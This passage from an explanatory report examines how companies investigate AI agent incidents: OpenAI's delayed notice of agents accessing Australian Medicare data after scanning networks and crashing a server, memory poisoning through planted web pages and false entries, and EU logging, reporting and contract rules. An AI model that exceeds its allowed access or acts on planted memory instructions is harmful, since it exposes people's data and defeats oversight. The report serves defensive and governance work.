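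The Australian government did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing past model activity for misbehaviour, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox for disclosures. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable, and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. His government set up a taskforce to examine the incident and whether anyone had broken the law.

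OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". At an Australian inquiry hearing in October, it admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

Citing documents tabled on 23 November, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the access by 12 August and that officials saw the email on 11 September, the day after it arrived. OpenAI may therefore not have known about the breach for the first 55 of the 84 days, and only the last 29, when it did know, can have been spent checking the facts.

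OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials the day it found the likely connection. But Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and held evidence that OpenAI needed. Australia had neither detected the breach nor asked any questions, so OpenAI faced less pressure to hurry.

The delay also limits what a victim can still check. If a website keeps access logs for 90 days, a notice on day 84 leaves six days to save them. With a 30-day limit, the logs from 18 June would have disappeared in July, before OpenAI found the breach. Someone searching the logs by date could also look at the wrong day, because 18 June was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in.

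### An enterprise with a poisoned hosted agent

If a provider hosts the agent's memory and traces, the enterprise may also have to wait for the provider to notice a problem. OpenAI's agents scanned networks and crashed a server, but the company let the tests continue. A memory entry that falsely lists a supplier as approved, as in the manufacturer's case, causes no such disturbance.

Slow notice would do the same damage as in Australia. The manufacturer's provider deletes session logs after 30 days. If it discovered the false entry on the day the agent wrote it, then spent 29 days checking the facts before notifying the manufacturer, the manufacturer would have one day to ask for the log.

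The provider would also decide who could examine its records, and on what terms. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how much of the agents' reasoning its invited investigators could publish, and a provider could give a customer the same reason for refusing a full trace. The customer should still keep session identifiers, account names and times in UTC so that it can ask precise questions. Shared details of this kind connected the two halves of the evidence in the Hugging Face case.

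In other respects a customer is better off than Hugging Face or the Australian government. It knows which agent misbehaved and which provider to ask, and its contract can set deadlines for notice and for preserving logs, in addition to any legal duties. It may also have its own exported records, such as memory versions and session transcripts from Claude Managed Agents. It also needs to examine far less data. Wijk and colleagues had to make sense of more than a thousand enormous transcripts, whereas the manufacturer might need only the session that wrote the false entry and the few that retrieved it.

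But OpenAI opened its records to outsiders after an attack that made headlines worldwide. A manufacturer that has lost a deposit on an order of valves can't expect a provider to let its investigators work on site for six days.

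## European law and contracts: who must keep logs and share them

OpenAI chose to let outside investigators see its agents' records, and it set the terms. A customer whose agent's memory has been poisoned needs a firmer guarantee of access, such as a legal right to the records or a clause in its contract. In the European Union, the AI Act requires some companies to keep logs. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives banks, insurers and other financial firms rights against their technology suppliers. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set deadlines for reporting incidents. None of these laws has specific rules for an agent's memory.

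### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

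The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, according to the legal texts in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Six months would have been enough for the manufacturer that paid a deposit to a fraudster, because it began to investigate on day 60. But the false entry in its agent's memory could have stayed active for a year, which is longer than the minimum period.

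Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product safety laws. The rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from the logging rules for years.

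Many office agents will never come under the AI Act's high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. An agent that orders valves or summarises email doesn't normally fall into any of these. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, but under the 2026 regulation, systems that only assist users, automate work or improve efficiency don't count as safety components.

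However, whether a system is high-risk depends more on its use than on the product. If a personnel department has an ordinary AI office assistant rank job applicants, the assistant is doing high-risk work. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system such a purpose can become its provider and take on the provider's duties, including keeping logs.

### Logs under a company's control

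The Act doesn't define "under their control". A sensible test is who can decide whether to keep or delete the log. Suppose an employer rents a recruitment agent from a software company that stores all the logs and offers no export. Under this test, the software company controls the logs and must keep them, while the employer has no duty to keep logs it can't access. If the company did allow exports and the employer saved a copy to its own storage, the employer would have to keep that copy for at least six months too.

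It's less clear who must keep the logs if the employer can read and delete them through an administrator's page but the software company can also delete them. Both arguably control the logs, so both should assume that the duty applies to them. The employer should also be able to show that it kept the logs, because IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the evidence that deployers lack.

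Under these rules, an employer that never takes a copy of the log has fewer duties than one that does, but it has no evidence of its own when something goes wrong. Article 19 requires the software company to keep the log but not to give it to the employer. Article 13 helps a little by requiring documentation on how deployers can collect and interpret the logs, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains. But Article 13 doesn't set a deadline for answering a customer who urgently needs the record of one session.

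A company that builds its own recruitment agent on a hosted platform and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer under the Act. The platform company, which stores the memory and perhaps the only full logs, may be neither. Articles 19 and 26(6) might then not require anyone to keep those logs.

Article 25(4) partly fills this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation added that breaches of this duty can be fined. But the provider and its suppliers still have to work out what the agreement should say about logs.

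### Whether a memory write is an event

Article 12, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires logging that can record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification"
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation

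The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. Other systems have no required format or fields.

Suppose a recruitment agent reads a planted web page and saves a false note that a certain college sells degrees. For months afterwards, it ranks that college's graduates lower. Saving the note probably isn't a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) did not foresee, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A developer who sells an agent with memory will have foreseen that it saves notes. If the developer had to foresee each particular note, almost any surprising entry might require a new assessment.

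The case for logging the write as an event relevant to a risk is much stronger. The note causes unfair treatment of applicants, and a record of the write is the most direct way to find its source. A developer could reply that Article 12 requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that logging the full context of each ranking is enough. But that context would show the false note without its source.

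The better reading is that a high-risk agent's log should include memory writes if the memory can affect decisions about people. The text doesn't settle this question, or whether the log must include the entry's content. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which could clarify both points.

Some technical guidance supports a broad reading. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends a log that can identify which inputs caused unwanted behaviour, and unique identifiers for the data a system used. A version number for the memory store would be a natural addition. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. It mainly concerns failures of delegation and human oversight, but a poisoned memory that an employee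 trusted could involve both.

### What financial firms can demand

DORA, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), goes further than the AI Act because it specifies what a financial firm's contracts with its technology suppliers must contain. DORA would normally cover a hosted agent as a service, whether or not the agent is high-risk. AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, separates the terms every contract must include from the additional terms for services that support critical or important functions. An agent that processes insurance claims could support such a function, but one that drafts internal newsletters probably wouldn't.

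| Contract | Terms most relevant to a poisoned memory |
|---|---|
| Every technology service | Help from the supplier in an incident, either free or at a price set in advance; return of data when the contract ends or the supplier fails; cooperation with regulators |
| Services for critical or important functions | All of the above, plus notice of developments that could seriously affect the service; rights of access, inspection and audit; a transition period for changing suppliers |

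*Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (Springlex, 2022) describes the rights of access, inspection and audit as "unrestricted". The firm can exercise these rights itself or appoint someone else to do so, and can copy relevant documents on site if they are critical to the supplier's operations. If an audit would affect other clients' rights, the firm and supplier can agree on "alternative assurance levels". An independent auditor's report might qualify.

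These rights are much stronger than anything the manufacturer has, but they don't guarantee that a useful trace exists. DORA requires the supplier to help in an incident but doesn't specify that this includes the raw text the agent read or a list of retrieved memories. The clause on returning data applies when the contract ends or the supplier fails, so it may not help during an investigation. An audit right also doesn't help if the supplier has already deleted the log.

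### A leak discovered on a Monday

Suppose a company learns at 09:00 on Monday that its hosted agent has emailed 3,000 customers' contact details to a stranger. The agent was following an instruction in its memory that nobody remembers giving. The table shows when the company must report the leak to the authorities under each law. The DORA deadlines are based on the company classifying the leak as a major incident at 13:00 and sending its first report at 17:00.

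| Law | Who must report | First report | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Thursday 09:00 | Further details as they become available | No fixed deadline |
| NIS2 | Organisations in certain sectors, such as energy and health | Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 | One month after the second report |
| DORA | Financial firms | Monday 17:00 | Thursday 17:00 | One month after the second report |

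Not every leak requires all these reports. Under the GDPR, a company does not have to tell the authority about a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. NIS2, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), applies its deadlines to significant incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes these as events that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or damage to other people. Under the legal text reproduced by Springlex (2022), the 24-hour warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the company suspects a malicious act. Financial firms generally report under DORA instead of NIS2.

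Under DORA, a firm must submit its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) allows a firm that classifies the incident after those 24 hours to report within four hours of classifying it.

On Monday morning, the company asks its provider for the session that wrote the instruction, and the support desk promises an answer within ten working days. If it takes that long, the answer will arrive after the first two reports are due under every law. The company can still meet those deadlines because its email system shows what the agent sent and to whom. The GDPR allows it to provide information in stages, and DORA requires the first report to describe the incident's origin only if that information is available.

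The final report is harder because DORA requires it to explain the root causes, which the company may be unable to do without the provider's logs. The report is due about 33 days after the discovery, so if the provider answers after two weeks, the company has about 19 days for analysis. If the provider took 29 days, as OpenAI did to notify Australia after documenting the Medicare breach, the company would have about four. A financial firm can get more time by telling its regulator before the deadline that the report will be late and why, but the provider's logs could still expire in the meantime.

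A provider that handles personal data on a customer's behalf is usually a "processor" under the GDPR. Article 33(2) requires it to notify the customer of a personal data breach "without undue delay", but sets no limit in hours. Under Article 28, the contract must require the processor to contribute to audits and to help the customer meet its breach duties, taking account of the information the processor has. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities normally treats the customer as aware of the breach once the processor has told it. A slow provider therefore doesn't necessarily make its customer miss the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator, but the people affected may find out much later.

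The provider may also argue that no breach occurred on its side, since nobody broke into its systems and the agent had permission to send email. OpenAI treated Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT's memory as a model safety issue, and a provider could treat a poisoned entry the same way. The customer would still have to report the leak, because strangers received personal data.

These deadlines may change. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* describes a proposal to raise the threshold for reporting and extend the GDPR limit from 72 to 96 hours, which would move the company's deadline from Thursday to Friday. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026, but the changes were not yet law when White & Case wrote about them after 27 July. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes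 another part of the proposal, a single entry point for all these reports. This would save paperwork but wouldn't get the company its logs any sooner.

### How current products compare

The six-month minimum is a useful benchmark even for agents that aren't high-risk. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default, but six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. A customer that had to keep those records for six months would fall one to four days short unless it changed the setting.

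Old memory versions in Claude Managed Agents can expire well before six months, so a customer would have to export them to keep them that long. Amazon Bedrock's invocation logs go to storage in the customer's account, so they would clearly be under the customer's control. The same is probably true of the monitoring data that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards puts in a customer's storage.

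Legal hold is a weaker point. As Copilot's memories showed, a customer can't assume that a hold covers everything the agent stores.

A provider can change both its service and the product documentation that describes it. An enterprise should therefore check whether its contract promises the documented export options and retention periods, and test whether the provider delivers them.

### Terms that would close the gaps

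| Gap | Contract term |
|---|---|
| The log omits memory | A record of every memory write, change, deletion and retrieval, with identifiers for the entry, the session and the source |
| The log expires before the memory | Continuous export to the customer's storage, or retention for the life of the entry plus the time needed to notice a problem |
| "Undue delay" has no fixed length | Notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, with updates as the provider learns more |
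| The provider sees no breach of its own systems | A definition of "incident" that includes unauthorised changes to memory |
| A support desk can't stop automatic deletion | A legal hold within one working day, covering entries, old versions, traces and logs, with written confirmation |
| "Assistance" is vague | The traces the customer requests within five working days, with fingerprints of the files and a description of the search |
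| Data may disappear when the contract ends | Export of memory, versions and logs before deletion |

The time limits are suggestions, but the Monday example shows why they need to be short. With a five-day limit, the company would have the traces by the following Monday and would then have about 26 days to find the cause. The fingerprints matter because a regulator might ask six months later for proof that nobody has modified a log, as Help Net Security points out.

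A provider can't agree to keep everything indefinitely, because the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. datenschutz notizen describes the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs as a legal baseline for retention schedules, though it applies only to high-risk systems. A customer requesting a legal hold should name the sessions, users and dates it needs. The GDPR's right to erasure exempts data necessary for legal claims, so one employee's erasure request need not destroy the evidence.

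Under the 2026 regulation, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, can also order companies it directly supervises to retain data it needs to check their compliance. But it can use the data it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a customer can't rely on this power to obtain evidence for its own dispute.

### Why providers may refuse

Providers have a good reason to refuse open access to shared systems, because an investigator might see other customers' prompts. In *DORA 134*, for example, somebody in Finland asked EIOPA, the European insurance regulator, how telecoms companies could grant the unrestricted access that DORA requires when Finnish law restricts who may see communications data. EIOPA rejected the question because its question service doesn't deal with conflicts that would require a change in the law.

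The objection is much weaker when a customer asks for records of its own sessions. The provider can usually separate these by account, and an independent auditor could examine any shared records.

Providers also worry about security. A full trace could reveal how their filters work or expose hidden instructions from the system prompt, and every copy of a log is another thing for an attacker to steal. A provider could reasonably remove filter details from the copy it shares if it marks each removal and keeps the original. It has less reason to withhold the text of a web page the agent read or an entry in the customer's own memory.

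Storage is unlikely to be the main cost of keeping logs. If a company runs 10,000 sessions a month and each produces a one-megabyte trace, 13 months of traces take up about 130 gigabytes, which costs $2.60 a month to store at a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. Long sessions with many images would cost more, but the larger expense is probably paying staff to answer urgent requests, check for other customers' data and testify about the records. DORA requires incident help to be free or have a price set in advance. Other contracts could reasonably copy this rule, since it prevents the provider from naming a price when the logs are about to expire.

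A small manufacturer may have to accept the provider's standard contract. Banks have more leverage because the law requires them to insist on certain terms. DORA also requires both sides to consider standard clauses written by public authorities. If a provider already offers such clauses to banks, the manufacturer could ask for the same ones.
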